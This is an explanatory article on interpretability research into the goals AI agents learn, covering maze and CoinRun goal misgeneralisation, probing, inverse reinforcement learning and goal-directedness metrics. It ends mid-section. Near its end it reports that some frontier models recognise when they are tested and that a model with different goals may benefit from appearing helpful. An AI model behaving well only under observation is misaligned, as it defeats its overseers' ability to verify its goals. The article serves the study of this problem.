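# How well researchers understand the way AI systems pursue goals, compared with how fast capabilities grow

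## What does it mean to pursue a goal, and to understand how a system does it?

AI developers train systems to do things such as win a game, repair software, or give answers that people rate highly. The trained system acts, often very competently, even though nobody wrote into it what it should aim for. Interpretability researchers look inside trained systems to find out what they have learned and how they compute. Part of their work is to establish what goal, if any, a system pursues and how it pursues it.

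Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to steer an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its situation and then acts. Each maze is a grid of squares, some of which are walls, and one square holds the cheese. Throughout training, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still walked to it in some mazes, but in others it went to the top-right corner instead. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then examined the network's internals to see what it was doing, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

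### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a long calculation. The maze network takes in an image of the maze as an array of numbers, passes them through 15 layers of arithmetic, and returns a probability for each possible move. Training sets the network's 3.5 million parameters, or weights, which determine this calculation and stay the same from one maze to the next. The intermediate results, called activations, depend on the input, so moving the cheese by one square changes many of them. About halfway through, the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16 by 16 that researchers call channels. Each channel works as a rough map, because each position in the grid corresponds to a position in the maze.

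The network as a whole computes a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Researchers usually write it as π(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*. At a fork, for example, the policy might assign a probability of 0.7 to going up and 0.3 to going right. The parameters completely determine the policy, but nobody can tell what the policy is by looking at them.

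Training sets the parameters by trial and error. The agent attempts a maze, the training program issues a reward if the agent reaches the cheese, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly so that rewarded moves become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar process for the largest models, in which algorithms adjust the strengths of a network's connections when it makes mistakes, and the network learns to detect patterns that no engineer coded by hand.

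The reward for reaching the cheese is a line in the training program, and the network contains no copy of it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that once training ends, what a system does no longer depends on the objective that shaped it. Deleting the reward function at that point would not change how the agent moves. The trained network is a set of unlabelled numbers that led the agent to the cheese in the training mazes. Given where the cheese was in those mazes, a set of numbers that led to the top-right corner would have earned much of the same reward.

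Hubinger and colleagues give a clearer example of the problem. Suppose every door in an agent's training mazes is red, and the agent earns a reward for reaching a door. An agent that learned to reach doors would earn the same rewards as one that learned to reach red things. To tell which goal an agent had learned, researchers would have to test it in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

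Developers can build very capable systems without understanding how those systems work. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only need to design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### Three things that "goal" can mean

Someone who says that the maze agent's goal is the cheese could be making any of three claims, and they can come apart.

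The claim may be about the designers, who rewarded the agent for reaching the cheese. Whatever the designers state or reward is called the specified objective. It can be a reward function, an instruction typed to a chatbot or a written code of conduct.

A claim about a system's goal may instead be about its behaviour. In this sense, the learned goal is the outcome that a trained system's actions tend to bring about, including in situations unlike its training. Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze agent pursues several goals depending on context, not just the cheese. The agent is more likely to go for the cheese when it is closer in a straight line, even after allowing for the number of steps the agent must walk. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system competently pursues something other than what its designers intended.

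The claim may instead be about the network's internal workings. A goal representation is information inside the network about a target outcome that causally influences what the network does. Information alone is not enough, since a network might encode the location of the cheese simply because the cheese is in the picture, and choose its moves based on something else.

Hubinger and colleagues draw a similar three-way distinction, between the base objective used in training, the behavioural objective that a system appears to pursue, and the "mesa-objective" that it uses internally. "Mesa-objective" is narrower than "goal representation", because it applies only to systems that search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. They stress that whether a system searches in this way is a fact about its internal structure, which behaviour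 alone cannot establish. For example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

A system can have a goal representation without doing internal search. A network that stores the position of the cheese and uses it to steer has one, even if it never compares two routes. A system can also have a learned goal without representing it. An agent with a fixed preference for moving up and right would keep reaching the top-right corner without representing the corner. Mini and colleagues traced internal machinery for the cheese but not for the corner, so it remains possible that their network reaches the corner this way. Whether any of this amounts to wanting something is a question for philosophy of mind.

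### Reading, intervening and reconstructing

Interpretability researchers do roughly three things with a trained network.

Researchers record a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs, and look for a pattern that varies with something in the world. Mini and colleagues plotted the channels of a maze-solving network for the same maze with the cheese in different places, and found by eye 11 of the 128 channels where the high values moved with the cheese. Where no pattern is visible, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that learns to predict a property from the activations, such as which square holds the goal.

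Researchers intervene by changing some activations partway through the calculation and letting the rest of the network continue from the altered values. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations of the eleven channels with ones recorded in a different maze, then looked at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The most probable move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, compared with 11% when its cheese was in the same place. The comparison is needed because any tampering might upset a network, and the 11% figure measures how often the swap changed the move for reasons other than the position of the cheese.

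They also intervened more directly by setting a single activation in one of the eleven channels to a large positive value. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

Reconstructing a network's computation is more ambitious than reading its activations and intervening on them. Sharkey and colleagues divide reconstruction into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the hypotheses. Work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, illustrates the difference. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read plans from a Sokoban agent's activations and verified by intervention that the plans affected its moves.

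In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a Sokoban network builds such plans. Particular channels each store future pushes in one direction. The parameters that connect these channels extend a plan forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Negative values at obstacles erase the last few steps so that another route can form. A programmer could write this down as an algorithm, but Taufeeque and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial.

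### Four grades of understanding

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. The phrase "we understand this agent" can also describe four quite different achievements.

| Grade | What a researcher can do | Evidence it requires |
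|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Forecast which outcome the system will pursue | Forecasts that beat a simple baseline on situations left out of the fitting |
| Location | Point to where the network carries information about the goal | Activations that follow the goal when it changes and other things stay put; for a probe, accuracy on fresh inputs |
| Redirection | Change which goal the system pursues by editing its internals | Behaviour that shifts towards the new goal, by more than under comparison edits, with unrelated behaviour intact |
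| Explanation | Describe the whole computation from input to action | Parts that reproduce the behaviour on their own, whose removal destroys it, and which leave little of it unaccounted for |

Researchers can partly predict an agent's choices without looking inside its network. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, and fitted a statistical model that used only three distances. The model correctly predicted the agent's choice in 82.4% of the mazes not used to fit it. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, so using the three distances removed a little over a third of the errors.

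Better forecasts would still not reveal the mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that two models with identical behaviour can run radically different computations, one relying on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. A test covers finitely many situations, so the two models may behave differently in an untested one.

Finding a goal in a model's activations does not by itself let researchers redirect the model. Arghal and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to walk to a goal square on a grid described in text. Nobody had trained it for this task, and the instruction specified its objective. Their probe could locate the goal from the model's activations to within about two squares on average. But when they altered activations in a single layer, at positions like those the probe read from, the model's moves did not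 change. Only edits across all layers at once had an effect, and only at certain points in the text.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a starker gap in three language models on a similar task. In 34% to 58% of the grid situations, depending on the model, a probe identified the best move from the activations while the model favoured a worse one. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the model's choice. An edit based on how activations naturally shift when one move becomes better than another changed the choice more reliably. Luo and colleagues trained the probe on the right answers, so its success shows that the activations contain enough information to rank the moves, but not that the model ranks them.

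Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by deleting that information and seeing whether the behaviour suffers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information. Researchers can also change a network's behaviour through activations they cannot readily decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image networks that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer activations flipped the network's answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from them.

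Explaining a system's behaviour takes more evidence than redirecting it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot's refusals. If changing some activations changes how often the model refuses, a researcher can conclude that the edit has this effect under the conditions tested. The result does not show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the edit will work against a new kind of attack.

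Mini and colleagues could partly control the maze agent's goal, but an unknown share of the computation behind it remained unexplained. They scored each edit to the network by the agent's average probability, per step, of taking the direct route to a square they had chosen. On 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave 0.647 and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Moving the cheese to the square scored higher still, so they inferred that the network has other cheese-seeking machinery they had not found. They could not steer the agent to some squares at all.

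The four grades are better treated as separate achievements, each needing its own evidence. Barez and colleagues warn that identifying a mechanism, and confirming it by experiment, does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour. Explanation should still help with the other grades. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical ends. Explanation is valuable largely because it could support forecasts about situations nobody has tested.

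All of this is hard even in a network of 3.5 million parameters whose possible goals are visible on a screen. GPT-OSS-20B is several thousand times larger, and it is still small compared with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the inner workings of general-purpose models "remain poorly understood". Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they expect that it may widen as models grow. For goals, the size of that gap depends on which of the four grades researchers have reached, for which systems, and what those systems can do.

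## Can a system's goal be read from its training or its behaviour?

Researchers would have less need to look inside a network if they could work out its goal from the outside. The outside evidence is what the developers asked for in training and what the finished system does.

### Where developers state objectives

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, but the training program uses only the numbers for situations that come up in training. Two reward functions that assign the same numbers in all of those situations lead to the same adjustments, and so to the same network, however much they differ elsewhere.

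A language model receives a prompt as input after training, and how it responds depends on its parameters. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* that developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly. This training can conflict with a prompt that asks for painstaking work.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, covers more situations than most prompts. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026),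 OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, while developers and users direct the models within those boundaries. The document therefore depends on training to take effect, and training can fall short. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Reuters.

### The coin at the end of the level

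Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), who trained the cheese-seeking maze agent, also trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and reaching it ended the level. "Reach the coin" and "go to the end of the level" therefore required the same behaviour throughout training.

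The researchers then placed the coin in random spots the agent could reach. The agent remained good at getting through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin, which was its intended goal, and carried on to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss a coin it could not see. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that. It may have been slightly attracted to the coin, or it may have been better at staying alive long enough to run into it.

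When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent was much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and varied the area in which the coin could appear. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent also came to pursue the coin when it kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward information from them.

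These fixes are encouraging, but the experimenters already knew which feature to vary. Even "go to the end of the level" was ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which showed that it was just moving right.

The training method also fits a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the adjustments to the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just to the left of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the same training had led the policy and the critic to rely on different stand-ins for the coin, neither of which the designers intended.

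Agents learned stand-ins for the intended goal in other games too. When an agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent, rewarded only for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce, went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need once they were plentiful. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a stand-in when it is simpler than the intended goal or comes up more often. Agents pick up keys more often than they open chests, and in the training mazes picking up a key nearly always led to opening a chest.

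### Working backwards to a reward function

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, assumes that it is optimal or nearly so, and searches for the reward function that explains it. However, many reward functions fit the same policy. A reward of zero everywhere fits any policy, because every policy then earns the same total. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged.

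A much larger family of alternatives comes from a construction called potential-based shaping. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each situation, and define a new reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s′*:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. In the sum of discounted rewards along a path, the Φ term added at each step cancels the one subtracted at the next. If Φ is zero where the path ends, the only Φ term left is −Φ at the starting point. The total for every path from that point changes by the same amount, so the same path is still best.

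Suppose an agent can leave a level by an exit, which gives a reward of 5, or climb to a ledge, which gives no reward, and then take a coin, which gives 10. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the potential Φ be 2 at the start, 20 on the ledge and 0 once the level is over.

| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Start to exit | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Start to ledge | 0 | 0 + 18 − 2 = 16 |
| Ledge to coin | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |

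Under R the exit is worth 5 and the coin route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under R′ the exit is worth 3 and the coin route is worth 16 + 0.9 × (−10) = 7. Both values are 2 lower, so the agent should still go for the coin. Yet R′ looks like the reward function of an agent that wants to be on the ledge and avoid the coin. Such an agent would still take the coin, because under R′ each step spent waiting on the ledge gives −2, and waiting forever gives a discounted total of −20, which is worse than the coin's −10.

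This kind of ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to predict the agent, because R and R′ rank all policies in the same way. Amin and Singh call it representational ambiguity. They distinguish it from experimental ambiguity, in which two reward functions fit all the behaviour seen so far but imply different behaviour elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues borrow this distinction. CoinRun is a case of experimental ambiguity, and moving the coin resolved it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) state in *General agents contain world models* that inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine a reward function only if the observer knows the optimal policy in multiple environments.

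### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

Some researchers ask only how well a given goal accounts for what a system does. Langosco and colleagues used one such test to distinguish agents pursuing the wrong goal from incompetent ones. They compared how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be under a policy with no goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to its goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

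MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned the idea into a continuous score. It rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. They start with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the proposed goal. They then imagine a family of model agents that pursue this goal with different degrees of skill, set by a number β. In a single choice, a model agent picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it nearly always picks the best option. The score is

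MEG(π) = max over β of E [ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

where π is the real system's policy, π_β is the model agent's, *d* is the option the real system picks in situation *s*, and *k* is the number of options. The sum runs over all its decisions, and E is the average over the situations and choices that arise when the real system acts. In words, the score is how much better the best-fitting model agent predicts the system's choices than blind guessing does.

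If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 90% of the time, the best-fitting model agent does too. The model's average log-probability is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.47, compared with log₂ ½ = −1 for blind guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.53 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a single two-way choice. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time also scores 0.53, with a negative β, because "avoids cheese" predicts its moves equally well.

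MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a grid world with a cliff, and made the task easier by widening the target from one square to four. The score for the true reward function fell because it measures evidence, and success on a task that more policies do well on is weaker evidence of the agent's goal. When they used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares explained its moves better than the reward function it was optimal for.

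MacDermott and colleagues also warn that the score covers only the situations in which the system acts. On CoinRun's training levels, "reach the coin" and "go to the end" lead to the same moves, so the two goals would score about the same. The score also depends on the choice of outcomes. Any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the top score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it produces.

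### Separating effort from ability

A system may fail to reach a goal because it is not pursuing it or because it is not able to reach it. Everitt and colleagues tried to tell these apart in language models by asking how much of its ability a model puts to use:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

A model would score 0.5 if it built 16.5 cm towers, when random towers averaged 15 cm and using its full ability would produce 18 cm ones. A model with limited skills can still score 1 if it does as well as those skills allow.

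The hard part is working out how well a model would do if it used its full ability. To estimate this, Everitt and colleagues broke block-stacking tasks into pieces and tested each piece separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It could measure the blocks' heights only roughly, but as many times as it liked. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers built by a model that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks it judged tallest.

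In early 2025, researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that involved measuring and stacking blocks. Newer models have since replaced all eight. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task, and most then stacked the blocks suboptimally. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort.

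A model's success did not always match its effort. No model was perfect at planning and building two equal towers amid random disruptions, but those same two models scored very high for effort because they built as well in the full task as they did when building was all they had to do. GPT-4o built almost flawlessly when that was the whole task but did no better than the others on the full one, so it scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

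Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only the goal in the prompt, so the results may have explanations other than low effort. For example, a model that stops after one measurement might be trying hard to be brief.

### Is there a fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind is objective. In their view, a score describes how well an observer's chosen model fits the system, not an underlying property of the system.

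They begin with two cases that are awkward for MacDermott and colleagues' formula. In the first, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, so moving at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. In the second, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random moves are again optimal. The formula gives zero in both cases because no choice affects the outcome. This is only a limited problem, since MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. In the second case, the mouse would behave the same way whether or not it wanted to reach the black hole.

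Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse going after cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it might or might not want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. Each of these descriptions can be split further, and no list of candidate goals is obviously the right one. A practical reply is that researchers need to separate only the candidates that would lead to different actions in situations they care about, though this assumes they know which situations those are. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions up front and use the measures only in suitable settings.

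A second mouse makes the calculation itself difficult. If both mice want the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that examining a system's internals would settle what its goal is. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. The experiment seems weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because the classifier used only weights, whereas the work on the maze agent relied on activations and on what happened when researchers changed them.

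### What behaviour leaves open even when the goal is known

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether an observer who knows a system's goal can predict what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the system chooses the best action according to its world model, which is its internal picture of how actions lead to outcomes. They also assume that this model is accurate about the effects of the system's decisions in the training environment, and that the observer has seen all of those effects.

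Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%. The AI then treats patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a level only 40% of the training patients had. One world model that fits all the training data implies that A would now work for 20% of patients and B for 80%. Another that fits equally well implies 80% for A and 40% for B. The training data never showed how the other 60% of patients would respond at that blood pressure, so an observer cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

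Bellot and colleagues work out exactly how much the observer can infer. In this example, the smallest advantage that the AI could see in B over A is

P_B(pressure at that level, treatment works) + P_A(pressure at that level, treatment fails) − 1

where each P is a share of all the training patients given that treatment. The shares are 0.4 and 0.2, so the sum comes to −0.4, and the AI might prefer A by that much. The observer could rule out A only if the sum were above zero. Neither share can exceed the proportion of patients at that blood pressure, so this could happen only if more than half of the training patients were already there. The observer can make firm predictions about a new condition only if it was already common in training.

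They also prove that if the AI learns that its environment has changed, but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision, whatever the training data looked like. Seeing the system in several environments does narrow the possibilities.

The AI's choice is harder to predict if it has learned a stand-in for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did. Bellot and colleagues suppose that the AI cares about its own notion of health, which indicates health at least 90% of the time when the intended measure does. The worst case for B then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the worst case is −1, and the data are no help in predicting the choice.

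### What behaviour does reveal

A system's behaviour can show a great deal about what it knows. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains an accurate model of its environment, and they gave a procedure for extracting that model.

Their procedure never looks inside the agent. It offers the agent compound goals of the form "achieve this or achieve that", where the two are incompatible, and records which one the agent sets about. A competent agent goes for the one that is more likely to succeed, so its choices reveal which outcomes are more probable. Enough of these choices pin down *P*, the probability that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. If the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent on every goal with up to *n* stages, the error in the extracted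 probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an event's true probability is 0.5 and the agent always does as well as possible (δ = 0), goals of 51 stages give an estimate of that probability to within 0.10, and goals of 201 stages to within 0.05. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible, the estimate from goals of 51 stages is still within about 0.14.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of this in a random environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the extracted model was still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. They also proved that the theorem does not extend to agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action, because even a perfect agent of that kind need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

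The theorem assumes that the experimenter gives the agent its goals, so an observer who does not know the goal cannot use the theorem to find it. The theorem would not help the observer of the medical AI either, because the two rival world models agree on every probability in the training environment and differ only about what happens when something outside that environment sets the blood pressure. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows only that the policy encodes a world model, which the agent might not use to plan.

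### When behaviour would be enough

An observer could infer a system's goal from its behaviour if several demanding conditions were met. The observer would have to consider the true goal as a candidate and see the system in situations where the candidates call for different actions. The observer would also need to know what the system believes about the situations it faces and how it turns goals into choices, including its typical mistakes. Finally, the system would have to act the same way whether or not anyone was testing it.

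The CoinRun agent came close to meeting all of these conditions. Its world was small, the researchers could rebuild that world at will, and the agent had only a few plausible goals. This let the researchers show that it was moving right rather than seeking the wall.

Language models are well suited to behavioural testing in one respect, because developers can put them through huge numbers of simulated situations at little cost. Every test on which two candidate goals imply different behaviour can eliminate one of them. But the list of candidates is open-ended, since a model that can discuss almost anything could in principle pursue almost anything, and a developer has to think of a possibility before designing a test for it. How models turn goals into choices is also uncertain. Everitt and colleagues found that models fell well short of what they could do, and Richens and colleagues note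 that current agents do not satisfy the rationality assumptions that decision theorists use to infer goals and beliefs from choices.

A system's beliefs are a further difficulty. Bellot and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that a system trained by reinforcement in an environment has accurate beliefs about that environment. But people use language models in settings that differ from training in ways nobody has listed. This is close to the case in which Bellot and colleagues proved that no decision can be ruled out.

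The last condition gets harder to meet as models improve. Arghal and colleagues argue that good behaviour is a weaker sign of good goals in more capable systems, because a system with a different goal may benefit from appearing helpful. Some frontier models already recognise when they are being tested. If a model behaves well in tests only because it recognises them, more tests that it recognises cannot distinguish it from a model with the goal its developers intended.

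## How is understanding measured, and how far does it reach in the smallest networks?

A network's behaviour is often consistent with several goals, so researchers look inside the network for the mechanism. They then need to know how much of it they have found. A plausible account of a few neurons may be wrong, or it may be right but explain very little of what the network does.

### Scores for partial explanations

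The easiest score to obtain is a probe's accuracy on new inputs. The grid-world experiments on language models showed that a network does not necessarily use what a probe finds. The score also depends on how powerful the probe is. For example, a large enough probe trained to identify the second largest of ten numbers could learn to work it out from the numbers themselves, and so score 100% before the network had computed anything.

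Researchers can instead keep only the parts of the network that they think matter, switch off the rest, and see how much of the performance survives:

share preserved = (performance with chosen parts − performance with nothing) / (performance of whole network − performance with nothing)

Suppose a network is right 95% of the time, 10% of the time with everything switched off, and 78% of the time with only the chosen parts running. The full network gains 85 percentage points over having everything switched off, and the chosen parts gain 68, so they preserve 68/85, or 0.8, of the performance. This score depends on what "switched off" means, because setting an activation to zero may do more damage than setting it to its average value. The score also tests only whether the researchers chose the right parts, and keeping the whole network would give a perfect score without explaining anything.

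Researchers can also test an explanation by using it to predict the results of interventions. Suppose they believe that certain activations store the first number a network reads. They run the network on 3 and then 5, but after the first step they replace those activations with the ones from a run that began with 9. If they are right, the network should give the same answer as it would for 9 and 5. The score is the proportion of swaps that match the prediction. It needs a baseline, because always predicting "no change" will score well if most swaps don't affect the answer. Even a perfect score on these swaps would show only where the network stores the number, not how it uses the number to compute an answer.

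These scores would be easier to trust if researchers could check them on networks whose workings they already knew. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, set two puzzles of roughly this kind. In each, solvers received a trained network and had to find the function that had labelled its training data and the mechanism by which the network worked. The second network was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* reports that its authors worked out how this network labels inputs but did not find the original function, which they argue the network never learned. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* says that its author initially thought this solution missed some things and might be mostly wrong, and remained unsure whether part of it was wrong.

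The puzzle-setter's answer described the training data, and a network can learn something else, as the CoinRun agent did. Researchers could avoid this by writing a mechanism into the weights by hand, so that they know the answer for certain, but a method that works on a hand-written network might fail on a trained one.

### Rival explanations of one network

Several explanations may score well on the same network, and some differences between them don't matter. In many networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged. Two descriptions that differ only in this way are equivalent, much like two reward functions that differ only by potential-based shaping.

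Some explanations are incompatible even though they imply the same behaviour. A network could find the second-largest number in a list by keeping track of the largest and the runner-up as it reads. It could also leave out each number in turn, find the largest of the rest, and see which omission lowers the maximum. Both methods always give the right answer, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. Intervening on the network's internal states can distinguish them if each explanation specifies where the network stores its intermediate results. Researchers who have tried only a few interventions may still be unable to rule out either explanation.

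An explanation of one network also does not necessarily apply to another trained on the same task. The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) describes research in which small changes to a network's architecture led to sharply different algorithms for the same problem.

### An explanation as an estimate

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a much stricter standard. ARC holds that to explain why a network does well, a researcher must be able to work out its accuracy from its weights. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and counting how often it is right. In January 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task.

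One of ARC's researchers admits that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the rule with a network that takes *n* bits as input. A rough analysis suggests that the network's average output is 0, but it returns 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimated average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, counting the hundred observed 1s and keeping the average of 0 for the remaining inputs, because there is no known reason to expect them to behave the same way. It would raise the estimate further only after finding the structure in the weights that makes the output 1.

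This is a strange and usually wasteful way to estimate an average, but it makes more sense if the network might behave well on the sampled inputs for a reason that does not apply to other inputs. ARC extends the rule to a network's parts, so a researcher who sees two neurons' activations rise and fall together on a hundred inputs is not allowed to assume that they always do.

Mathematical proof would be stricter still. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small transformer and proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Their longest proof checked every possible input and gave the tightest bound. Shorter proofs used the network's structure but gave looser bounds, because a proof has to allow for the worst way the network's parts could interact. ARC dropped this requirement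 and approximated the interactions. Its estimates for the same transformer were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were.

A mechanistic estimate can be very poor. For a network with ten possible answers, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate that takes no analysis. ARC therefore judges estimates by two tests.

### Error against compute

ARC's more practical test compares an estimate's squared error with the error of sampling, for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is *p* and a researcher tries it on *N* random inputs, the average squared error of the result is

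p(1 − p) / N

If a network is right 95.3% of the time, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 runs typically gives an error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as accurate and takes no more computation than those runs. A single estimate might be close by luck, so the comparison has to be averaged over many similar networks. Adding random noise to the weights of one network produces them with little computation.

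ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least this well, given suitable information about a network's structure. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability that is tied to practical value.

### Surprise accounting

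The other test asks how surprising the network's performance still is once someone has the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits: an event with probability *q* carries log₂(1/*q*) bits, so a coin landing heads carries one. The total has two parts:

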